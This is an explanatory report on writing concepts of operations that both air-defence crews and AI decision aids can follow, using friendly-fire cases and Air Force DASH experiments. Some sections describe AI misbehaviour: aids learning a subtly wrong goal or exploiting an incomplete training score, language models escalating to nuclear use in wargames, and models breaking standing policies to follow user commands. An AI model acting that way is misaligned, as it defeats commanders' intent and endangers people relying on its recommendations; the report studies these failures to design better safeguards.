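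The crew and the system disagreed about the aircraft's altitude, and the system was right. In the six-cause scheme, this was a misread or misreported display combined with wrong information about the aircraft's identity. The rules were not the problem. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, judged that the captain had made the correct decision on the facts available to him. An aid that applied the same rules to Aegis's own data would have registered a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal. It might then have advised against firing, and that disagreement could have saved the airliner.

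Galliott's criticism of the interface is stronger. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry noted that the large screens used by the captain couldn't show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying ways to show on those screens whether a contact was ascending or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, such as a loss of altitude, just before firing. A CONOPS and its drills could require that check, but they couldn't ensure that people read the altitude correctly.

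The inquiry never fully explained the false reports of a descent. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject data that don't fit what they expect. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, describes a mix-up of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier, so when the captain asked about 4474, the answer he got described the jet. If this account is right, the system contributed more to the error than "performed as designed" suggests. Both explanations could be right, since the mix-up could have led the crew to believe the airliner was descending, and stress could then have led them to reject data that showed otherwise.

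The importance of the altitude is also uncertain. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

According to Cox, the overconfidence in Aegis that day was on the nearby frigate USS Sides, not on Vincennes. The frigate's commander saw the contact climbing and judged it to be an airliner, but he didn't transmit his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture.

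### Patriot in 2003: agreement on the wrong answer

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado because they accepted the system's wrong classification of it as a threat.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into that loss found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's criteria covered the many such missiles in use worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly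 and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Tornado case had several overlapping causes. The failed signal and the missing equipment were problems of information, and the early shot was partly a problem of timing. The broad criteria were a problem of rules, because the software's general settings didn't match what planners knew about one particular enemy. Programming the theatre's assessment into the system is the sort of measure Cruz and colleagues propose, so the Tornado is better evidence for their remedy than the Vincennes. Giving the crew a document without changing the software would have helped less, because the crew was inclined to trust the system's output.

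The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system ran largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the batteries faced few missiles and an enormous number of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to be more involved, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

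Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compares the two services in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis crews write and test "doctrine statements", the Navy's term for programmed settings that determine how the system responds to particular kinds of threat and how much it may do by itself. The captain decides when to activate them. Patriot crews in 2003 had much less influence over how their system behaved. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued that their training relied too much on routine drills and that they trusted the automation uncritically.

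Doctrine statements are an existing practice much like programmed policy, because the people who use the rules also put them into the machine. People who have written a rule are well placed to notice when it doesn't fit the situation. However, the comparison between Aegis and Patriot is only a case study, and the two also differ in who makes the decision. An Aegis cruiser has an experienced captain on board, while a Patriot battery may leave the decision to a lieutenant with poor communications. Aegis ships have also been involved in serious errors, including the Vincennes shootdown and the Navy's worst recent friendly-fire incident.

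### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and the missile aimed at the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the jets appeared on screen as "unknown" and that the ship's crew thought they were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles.

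Two systems should have prevented the shootdown, but both had been failing for weeks. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16 lets ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. They had just come on duty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

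The label "unknown" was therefore much weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft than they supposed. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a healthy IFF system misses 5% of friendly aircraft. A contact that doesn't answer is then about 95% likely to be hostile. If the system misses half of all friendly aircraft, the figure falls to 67%, and if it misses all of them, the figure stays at 50%. The label is the same in all three cases, so a crew that doesn't know the condition of its own equipment could be badly wrong even with the right rules and the right label.

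Part of the failure involved an air-defence brief. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the air wing had prepared the brief, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it. Gettysburg's captain was surprised when strike jets were reassigned to air defence that night, and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. TWZ adds that Gettysburg took no part in planning the day's strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. If every unit had received an agreed brief, the crew might have expected returning jets.

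It might not have been enough, though. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when something looks wrong) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. None of these accounts describes the ship's system recommending one action while the crew chose another. The crew was wrong about the state of its equipment, and a comparison of recommendations would probably have missed that.

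The United States has lost at least four more fighters to apparent friendly fire in 2026. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and US Central Command attributed the losses to apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after incorrect targeting by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary finding reported in Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Working out which of the six causes applies to these losses will require evidence of what the crews saw and what their equipment showed them.

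### Aids that learn almost the right goal

When an aid follows hand-written rules, investigators can look up the rule it applied, but an aid that uses machine learning may have no such rule. Its builders train it on examples or simulated engagements and score the results, and it may end up with a goal slightly different from doctrine.

Sometimes the score used to train the aid leaves out something the CONOPS requires. Suppose the crew must hold some interceptors in reserve for a second wave, but the simulation ends after the first. Unused interceptors add nothing to the score, so training favours firing them all. The aid will get excellent scores but leave the crew with no interceptors for the second wave.

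An aid can also learn the wrong goal, even when it is scored correctly, if the training cases are too similar. Suppose the port was more valuable than the airfield in all 10,000 simulated engagements. "Defend the more valuable site" and "defend the port" would then lead to the same choices and scores, so nothing in the training would favour the right goal. If the commander later reverses the values and programmers enter them correctly, the aid will have the same values and track as the crew but may still recommend the port. Fixing this requires retraining and testing the aid on cases in which the airfield is more valuable.

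Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained software to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the software often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

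A preference for simple rules can make this more likely. Cruz and colleagues cite work by Dietterich and Kong on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. If the learning method finds a small tree that classifies the training data correctly, it doesn't try larger ones, so it could stop at a rule as simple as "defend the port."

In the students' ship-defence scenario, an aid on a destroyer has seen many drone swarms, all harmless, and fails to recognise a smaller swarm that attacks. Cruz and colleagues point out that an enemy could cause this by sending harmless drones until the aid learns to ignore them. The aid misjudges the drones, but its goal may be fine, so better data on hostile swarms could fix the problem. More accurate tracks would not fix an aid that has learned to favour the port, because the fault there is in its goal.

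### People and language models in wargames

Users can tell a language model its goals in written instructions, much as a commander instructs a staff. Those instructions could include the CONOPS, but the model might still not make the choices people would. Wargames offer some evidence on whether people and models that start from similar instructions make similar choices.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams to play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same roles. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the broad outline but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players.

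The result most relevant to a shared CONOPS is that telling a model its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its decisions. A background description is weaker guidance than a direct order, so a priority list might well have had more effect. The study also used models from 2024, which are now several generations old. Still, it suggests that giving a model a document doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

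Newer models are far more capable, but they may still not share a staff's priorities. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. The games are evidence of how readily these models escalated, but because no humans played, we can't tell from them how far a human staff with the same orders would have chosen differently.

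## Writing a concept of operations that both can follow

A crew and an aid can start from the same sentence and reach different decisions. Suppose the sentence is "Defend the airfield before the port," and a battery has one interceptor left. An officer may treat the sentence as a strict order and defend the airfield even if the shot will probably miss. The aid's programmers may turn it into the values from the earlier example, 6 for the airfield and 4 for the port. If the officer and the aid use the same estimates, a 0.4 chance of saving the airfield and a 0.8 chance of saving the port, the aid will recommend the port, and both choices will be consistent with the sentence.

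The writer could have prevented this by adding "unless the chance of saving the airfield is less than two-thirds of the chance of saving the port." An officer can remember that threshold, and it is where the aid's calculation switches from one site to the other.

### What the writers have to settle

Whoever writes a shared CONOPS has to settle seven things. The sample wordings below are invented and assume a battery that starts the day with 12 interceptors.

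| What to settle | Wording a trained officer can interpret | Wording an aid can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priorities | Defend the airfield before the port | Airfield = 6, port = 4; recommend the option with the highest value × chance of success |
| Conditions that change it | Shift to the port while the convoy is in | Set port = 8 when the watch officer logs the convoy's arrival, and port = 4 when the officer logs its departure |
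| Thresholds | Engage when an attack is imminent | Recommend firing when the predicted impact point is within 2 km of a defended site and impact is less than 90 seconds away |
| Who decides what | The battery commander controls engagements | Accept an order to fire at an aircraft only from the battery commander, and at a ballistic missile from the commander or the watch officer |
| Which source prevails | Check reports against the best source available | If a reported altitude differs from the radar's by more than 1,000 feet, use the radar's and display both |
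| How long each has | Respond promptly | Recommend within 5 seconds of identification; start a 20-second clock for the watch officer's answer |
| What happens when no rule fits | Act within the commander's intent | Display "no rule applies" with the track and the available options, and recommend nothing |

American air-defence commanders already have a ranking to start from, the joint force commander's defended asset list. Under US Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander assigns units such as Patriot batteries to protect places on it. But a ranking gives only the order, and an aid that weighs options also needs figures for how much each place is worth relative to the others. If the airfield is worth 6 and the port 1, the airfield is the better choice even when its chance of being saved is only a fifth of the port's. If the port is worth 5, the airfield is the better choice only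 when its chance is more than five-sixths of the port's.

Every condition that changes the priorities needs a start, an end and a person who reports it. An officer who sees a convoy arrive will realise that the port now matters more, but the aid will keep using the old value until someone enters the arrival into it.

Quantities need the same care. "Keep a third of the interceptors in reserve" could mean a third of the original stock or a third of what remains. A crew that starts with 12 and uses the first reading will stop firing when four are left. An aid that recalculates the third from the current stock after every shot can fire until it has one left. Writing "keep four interceptors in reserve" avoids the ambiguity.

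Officers apply words such as "imminent" by judgement, and two officers will interpret them slightly differently. An aid needs a numerical threshold, which can make its recommendations unstable when an estimate is close to it. Suppose the aid recommends firing when the probability that a contact is hostile reaches 0.80. If the estimate wavers between 0.79 and 0.81, the recommendation will appear and disappear with each radar sweep. Engineers commonly deal with this by setting two thresholds, so that the recommendation appears at 0.80 and disappears only below 0.70.

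A threshold is also useful only if the number compared with it is reliable. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot whose sensor reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits what the model learned in training, so it may mean little in fog or if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor. Writers who set a confidence threshold should therefore state the conditions in which it applies.

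A commander has to delegate more than the authority to fire. US Air Force doctrine also lists authority to identify a contact and authority to commit forces against it, and it favours delegating all three to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and other guidance allow. For a crew with an aid, the writers should state who holds each power for each kind of threat, who takes over if that person can't be reached, and whether the aid may ever exercise it. With such a list, the junior officer in the fictional destroyer scene would have known that the laser could fire while he was on the telephone to his captain.

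The writers need to rank the sources of information separately for each kind of fact, because the best source varies. A radar is usually more reliable than a spoken report on an aircraft's altitude, but a pilot who can see the aircraft is more reliable than the radar on its type. The writers also need a test for when to disregard a source. One such test might be "Count a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile aircraft only if the equipment has passed a check within the last hour." On USS Gettysburg, an hourly check would probably have alerted the sailors coming on watch that the equipment was faulty.

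Time limits should come from the physics of the engagement. The cruise missile in the earlier example arrives 100 seconds after the ship first detects it. Suppose tracking and identification take 20 seconds, and an order to fire is useless after the 70th second. The crew and the aid then have 50 seconds to decide. If the commander wants time for a second shot, and the first interceptor's flight and the kill check take 25 seconds, the first order has to go out by the 45th second. That leaves 25 seconds to decide, which the table splits into 5 for the aid and 20 for the officer. The writers also have to specify when each clock starts, since an officer who counts 20 seconds from detection would have none left by the time the aid had identified the missile.

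The last row of the table only works if the aid can detect that no rule fits. Software built on hand-written rules will apply those rules to any case, however odd, unless its builders give it limits. The writers can define these limits by specifying which types of threat the rules cover, how many tracks they can handle at once, and which sensors must be working. They should also give the crew a default action for cases outside the limits, because an incoming missile may hit if the crew does nothing.

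Sometimes two rules apply but conflict, as when the priority list calls for a shot that the reserve rule forbids. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers gave several language models written policies and ten commands for running a guarded site. Some models did what the user asked but broke a policy, and some sent several units to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. Others changed or refused the unsafe instructions. One very small model, Gemma-2B, made no mistakes, so this kind of failure is avoidable. Ten commands are too few to rank the models, but the failures show why a CONOPS needs to state whether a user's order overrides a standing policy, and which policies no user may override.

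### Precise rules and commander's intent

Precise rules like those in the right-hand column cover only the cases their writers thought of, so not every line should take that form. Six kinds of threat, five defended sites, four levels of remaining ammunition and three states of identification make 360 combinations, without counting weather or simultaneous threats. Writers can add exceptions, but each exception can clash with others, and a crew has to remember them all. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

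Armies deal with unforeseen cases through commander's intent. Another paper with the same main title as Devitt's, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), cites Australian doctrine, in which a statement of intent covers how the force will carry out the operation as well as its purpose and desired end. According to the doctrine, mission command, in which subordinates decide for themselves how to achieve what the commander wants, is impossible without such a statement.

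The drawback of relying on intent is that people interpret it differently. In an experiment published in 2000, company commanders in four US Army battalions received their battalion commander's order, including the intent. Researchers then gave them situations that the plan didn't cover but in which the intent was still enough to guide a decision. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. In three of those cases the match was a coincidence, and in another three the two officers' decisions were substantially different, which leaves 11 real matches (34%). Officers who had served longer under the same commander did not clearly do better. Some of the mismatches came from doctrinal terms such as "delay", which the two officers defined differently.

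These were trained officers from the same army who had a week to study the order. A crew that shares only a statement of intent with its aid should therefore expect to disagree with it often, and may well disagree with its own commander too.

Commanders also leave a lot unsaid, which makes their orders harder for machines to follow. Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an Australian Army paper, argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines because it is ambiguous and depends on context. In one of Freestone's examples, a commander may never mention wanting to avoid casualties because everyone with the same training takes it for granted. Nobody can extract that wish from the order alone. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) makes a similar distinction in designing a planning tool. Software can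 extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from an order's text, but the inferred tasks, which a commander adds because the mission seems to need them, depend on that commander's judgement.

Freestone also recommends against using systems that take instructions in ordinary language for any task that involves a lot of trust or autonomous decisions. The argument probably doesn't support so broad a ban. Part of it rests on the failure of attempts since the 1960s to program computers in plain English, but today's language models are much better at working out what people mean. The point about unstated wishes still holds, however capable the reader is. If the commander hasn't written a preference down and the reader has no other way to learn it, the reader can only guess.

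Armed forces already restrict language to reduce this guessing. They use standard formats for orders and require people to read messages back. They have also worked on battle management languages, in which each expression has one meaning that software can process. According to Freestone, none of these languages yet works both between people and between people and machines. For some time, a crew and an aid will probably need two wordings of the same policy, as in the table, and the commander should approve both.

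Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is more willing to give machines intent, and wants commanders to lead AI agents much as they lead people, with a clear intent and freedom to act on it. The evidence that agents can follow intent is weak, since it comes from a hobby project in which Nichols's agents search for underpriced computer hardware. But Nichols has a good reason for also wanting commanders to match the intent to what each agent has proved it can do. One recent model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a task that takes ten seconds. An aid that follows the commander's intent well against missiles might therefore follow it badly against drones.

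The best compromise is probably a concept of operations that combines rules, values and intent. Absolute limits, such as never firing into a civil air corridor without the commander's order, should be precise rules for both the crew and the aid. Priorities should be values, so that they can be traded off. Intent should guide the crew in everything else, while the aid supplies tracks and options.

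Each rule should also include its reason. Suppose a rule reads "Keep four interceptors until 0600, because we expect a second raid at dawn." If the second raid comes at 0400, the crew can see that the rule no longer serves its purpose, but the aid will keep holding back four interceptors for two more hours. Writing down the reason makes this gap easy to notice, so the writers can add "or until the watch officer logs the end of the second raid."

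The battalion experiment also suggests a way to check a draft in an afternoon, without using an aid. The drafter can give it to several officers separately, along with 20 awkward situations, and ask each of them what they would do. The wording needs more work wherever their answers disagree.

### Directives given in advance

If an engagement will be too fast for anyone to think it through, a commander can make some of the decisions beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls the result an advance control directive. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would or wouldn't want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

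Preparing the concept of operations matters as much as the document itself. A commander works through possible engagements in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and people with operational experience. They slow down fast engagements to examine each decision, then authorise particular actions and the conditions that trigger them. Orders for people leave room for interpretation, but Devitt expects orders for machines to set out many more options and approved paths between them. These orders also have to cover what the machine must not do and when doing nothing would be wrong.

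Devitt suggests nine kinds of content. Three overlap with the seven matters in the table: authorised missions and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and lines of responsibility. Legal obligations, safety procedures and plans for recovering damaged equipment would usually appear in other documents. The remaining three are easy to leave out of a CONOPS and worth adding: what the machine can and can't do, the terrain and weather in which the directive holds, and the records the machine must keep for later review.

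For an air-defence battery, a directive might read: "Between 0200 and 0600, if nobody answers within 20 seconds, the aid may fire at a ballistic missile predicted to hit the base. It may not fire at aircraft. This authority lapses if either radar fails." The commander has made this decision while calm and with advice, and is responsible for the result.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, from the US National Defense University, goes further and proposes building the commander's intent and limits into AI systems, where they would apply continuously. Human control would then depend less on people stepping in at the right moment.

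Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a great deal of evidence that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and the choices that arise are rarely the ones the patient discussed. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions whose behaviour people have planned for. This is a fair answer for ballistic missiles, since a warhead falling towards a base leaves little to interpret, but it is much weaker for an aircraft that has strayed off course and stopped answering its radio.

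Doctors and courts also give an advance directive more weight when the patient was well informed. By the same reasoning, a commander who has seen only the aid's successes hasn't made an informed decision by signing the concept of operations, so the simulations should include cases that the aid gets wrong.

### The DASH experiments

The closest public evidence on how people and software work from the same guidance comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In these experiments, software teams build planning tools and military crews try them.

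DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, focused on matching aircraft and weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce 10 options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per option. But some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the experiments, gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor recommended for cloudy weather, when the sensor couldn't detect the target.

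A CONOPS written for people typically leaves out the knowledge needed to avoid that kind of mistake. An experienced planner knows that cloud defeats an infrared sensor and might never think to write it down. Claude also blamed the two-week schedule for giving the developers too little time to build in checks.

The U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) gave a more favorable account, saying the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, it said, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If so, at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations had one cause, and one well-chosen line of guidance might have prevented them.

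DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of those plans viable and tactically valid. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

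Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the human planners and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target. Many of the people were overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," said Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment. The developers of the best tool had also prepared the briefing for their software by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages.

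The gap between 97% and 48% overstates how much better the tools would be in ordinary service. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had one hour and had to use unclassified approximations of the data they knew. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

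The 97% is also the score of the best of six companies' tools, and picking the top score tends to overstate that tool's true rate. If six equally good tools each had a true rate of 80%, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the best would score about 89% on average by luck. Luck on that scale can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the typical tool may have done much worse than the best one. DASH-3 also didn't retest the fault with clouds. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

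Even so, the result is a good argument for preparing a document for its reader. The winning team converted the 20-page briefing from the form in the left-hand column of the table to the form in the right-hand column for its software. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the people, for example by condensing the briefing to a card of priorities and limits, although forgetting was one of their main problems. We don't know how much the preparation contributed to the result, because the Air Force reported no trial of the same tool with the unprepared briefing.

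The scores don't measure agreement, though. Evaluators judged whether each plan was viable, and didn't count how often the people and the tool chose the same plan. Two viable plans can be completely different, such as attacking from the north or from the south. If each side had offered one plan for each problem, scores of 97% for the tool and 48% for the people would be compatible with any agreement rate from 0% to 51%. The sides could have chosen the same plan only where both plans were viable, which is at most 48% of problems, or where neither was, which is at most 3%.

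The Air Force has run at least two further rounds in 2026. In May, an experiment called MASH linked three kinds of tool from different teams. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommends what could be done about a target, another ranks the forces that could do it, and a third adds the support they would need. An air battle manager reported completing five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Crews looked for flaws in the tools' logic while the developers sat behind them making changes, and the second week produced more and better plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was not finished. Chaining tools makes the wording of a CONOPS more important, because three teams could turn the same priority into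 three different rules.

The July round came closer to testing shared guidance. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, and Ohlund described problems with no perfect answer. The crews and the software would both have had to take in each change and apply it immediately. Henley gives no figures for how well either did.

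## Programming the same policies into the aid

A commander may approve a policy in two wordings, one for the officers and one for the aid, but someone has to turn the second into working software. The five main ways are to write if-then rules, send orders in a standard machine-readable language, set weights in an optimiser, train the aid on examples, or give a language model the document itself. With any of them, the result can depart from the text, even when the text is one short sentence.

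### One sentence, eight cases

Suppose a CONOPS contains the sentence "Defend the airfield first unless the port holds a troop ship, or the airfield has been evacuated." A battery has one interceptor left, and a missile is heading for the airfield. Three yes-or-no facts matter, giving eight combinations: whether a troop ship is in port, whether everyone has left the airfield, and whether a second missile is threatening the port.

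| Troop ship in port? | Airfield evacuated? | Port under threat? | What an officer might do | Could two officers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Defend the airfield | No |
| No | No | Yes | Defend the airfield | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Defend the port | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Defend the port | No |
| Yes | No | No | Defend the airfield, or hold the interceptor for the ship | Yes |
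| No | Yes | No | Defend the empty airfield, or hold the interceptor | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Defend the empty airfield, or hold the interceptor for the ship | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Defend the port, or defend the airfield because aircraft are still parked there | Yes |

The problem is the word "unless", which removes the airfield's priority without replacing it. Officers will all choose the same new priority when a missile is heading for a troop ship, but they may choose differently in the other four cases with an exception.

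If nobody notices these cases, the programmer will settle them by accident. The obvious rule is "if there is a troop ship or the airfield is empty, defend the port; otherwise, defend the airfield." If a troop ship is in a port that nobody is attacking and a missile is heading for an occupied airfield, an aid following this rule would find nothing to shoot at near the port and let the missile hit the airfield.

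A careful programmer might spot this and add "and the port is under threat" to the condition. But most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so without brackets the condition means "there is a troop ship, or the airfield is empty and the port is under threat." The aid would still abandon the airfield whenever a troop ship was in a port that wasn't under threat. Putting brackets around the two exceptions changes the result in two of the eight cases.

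The author of the document has to settle the disputed cases, because a programmer has no authority to give up an airfield and may not know why it matters. The author might choose these three rules, which the aid would try in order:

1. If the port is under threat, and it holds a troop ship or the airfield is empty, defend the port.
2. Otherwise, if the airfield is empty, hold the interceptor.
3. Otherwise, defend the airfield.

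These rules give one answer in every row of the table, but the facts need definitions too. The airfield might count as evacuated when the order goes out, or only when the last person has left. Any of the facts may also be unknown, which raises the number of combinations from eight to 27.

### If-then rules and Aegis doctrine statements

An if-then program is a list of rules, each with one or more conditions and an action. Whenever the sensors update a track, the software checks it against the rules. If the track meets all of a rule's conditions, the software takes that rule's action, which may be anything from an alert to a launch.

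The best-known military example is the doctrine statements that Aegis crews write. According to *Fire Control Systems*, part of a Navy training text, these statements control the radar, weapons-control and command-and-decision programs. An invented example is "If a track is below 100 metres, is closing at more than 250 metres a second and doesn't answer IFF, alert the air-defence officer."

In Aegis, one computer keeps the tactical picture and another applies the doctrine to it, according to Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. The ship controls the doctrine software on board, so a crew can adapt the rules to its situation without waiting for a new version of the whole system. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), so automatic rules are also a practical necessity.

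If-then rules depart from the written policy mainly because they can use only data the system has. Radar can't measure hostile intent, so rule writers have to use speed, height and heading instead, and an aircraft flying low and fast for a harmless reason may meet every condition. Filters carry a similar risk. Defense Media Network mentions that doctrine can stop the system from wasting effort on slow-flying seabirds. A filter that relied on speed alone could also remove a slow drone.

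A missile-defence design illustrates how meaning gets lost when English is translated into rules. In *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, Sanders (2009), a naval officer, designed a unit that would store the rules of engagement and return "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". Sanders proposed ten numbered policies, each beginning "Shoot if". One requires data from three sources, another requires at least an 80% chance of success, and another requires a database updated within the past ten days.

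Sanders never says whether all the policies must hold or whether one is enough. If one is enough, a fresh database would justify firing at anything. If all must hold, the unit would need an operator's override even when three sources agree, because the sub-policy for two sources requires one. Sanders presumably meant that either of the two source policies must hold, along with all the others, but a programmer would have to guess that.

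The translation itself omits another condition. In English, the second policy applies to missiles "identified as a threat". The rule Sanders derived from it requires only coordinates, time, speed and weapon type, so taken alone it would allow a shot at a friendly missile.

Sanders left open whether software could find and correct conflicts between rules. Finding them is easy when the conditions are yes-or-no facts. Even 20 such facts make only about a million combinations, so an ordinary computer can check them all and list every one in which two rules call for different actions. The person who writes the rules then decides which one takes priority.

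### Orders in a standard language

Doctrine statements work within one type of system, so a headquarters that wants to send the same policy to several different aids needs a language they all accept. One candidate is C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published in 2020 for exchanging orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots.

A staff officer, or software working from the plan, breaks an order into tasks and fills in fields such as who will do what, where and when. The software then checks the message against the standard's list of fields and permitted values, and the receiving system converts each task into its own commands. The staff can also send the same message to a simulator first, to watch a simulation of the order before an aid acts on it.

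The format check catches a missing time or a misspelled unit, but it can't catch a correctly formatted order with the wrong content, such as one that swaps the airfield and the port. The receiving systems can also act on the same word differently. One aid might treat "defend" as covering anything predicted to land within 2 km of a site, and another might use 5 km. A standard language therefore needs a standard description of how each system acts on it.

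Conditional policies are harder to express than single tasks. To send the sentence about the airfield, the staff would have to write its conditions in a form the receiving aids support. If they put "unless the port holds a troop ship" in a free-text remark instead, a person reading the order would see the exception, but the aids might ignore it.

### Weights in an optimiser

An optimiser recommends the action with the highest score, as the aid did in the earlier examples, so the author's policy must be written as numbers. For the battery with one interceptor, the weights could be 6 for the occupied airfield, 1 for the empty airfield, 4 for the port, 8 for the port with a troop ship, and 2 for keeping the last interceptor. If a shot has a 0.8 chance of saving either site, these weights reproduce the author's choice in all eight cases. With an empty airfield and a quiet port, for example, a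 shot scores 0.8 and keeping the interceptor scores 2, so the aid holds the interceptor.

The aid's recommendations can stop matching the policy when the chances change. If both sites are under threat, a troop ship is in port, and the chance of saving the port falls to 0.5, the port scores 4.0 and the occupied airfield 4.8. The aid will then recommend the airfield, although the author gave the port priority. An author who wants the ship to come first whatever the odds needs to program that priority as a rule.

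In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023) split a naval engagement into 28 functions to study where AI could help. They suggest ranking threats and selecting an attack with utility functions, which are formulas for scoring options. They list verifying the rules of engagement as a separate function. Designers would do well to keep this check separate in the software too, so that a high score can never outweigh a prohibition.

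Planners may not realise whether they are giving a tool a limit or a weight. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, imagine a future planning tool that staff could steer by stating a limit, such as keeping between 800 and 1,000 metres above mountains, raising the weight on an objective, or giving feedback on alternative plans. As a limit, the altitude instruction would rule out a flight at 700 metres. As a weight, it would permit one if the gain were large enough. The tool's screen would have to make that difference obvious.

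### Training on examples

Feedback on alternative plans is a form of training. People collect real or simulated engagements, label each with the action that the CONOPS requires, and adjust the model until its choices match the labels, without writing down the rule.

An aid trained this way can easily miss exceptions because they are rare. Suppose the airfield is empty in five of 1,000 training examples. An aid that ignores evacuation can still match the labels in 99.5% of them, so its builders may see an excellent score and stop. They should make each exception much more common in the training examples than it would be in service, and include pairs of examples that differ only in whether the airfield is empty.

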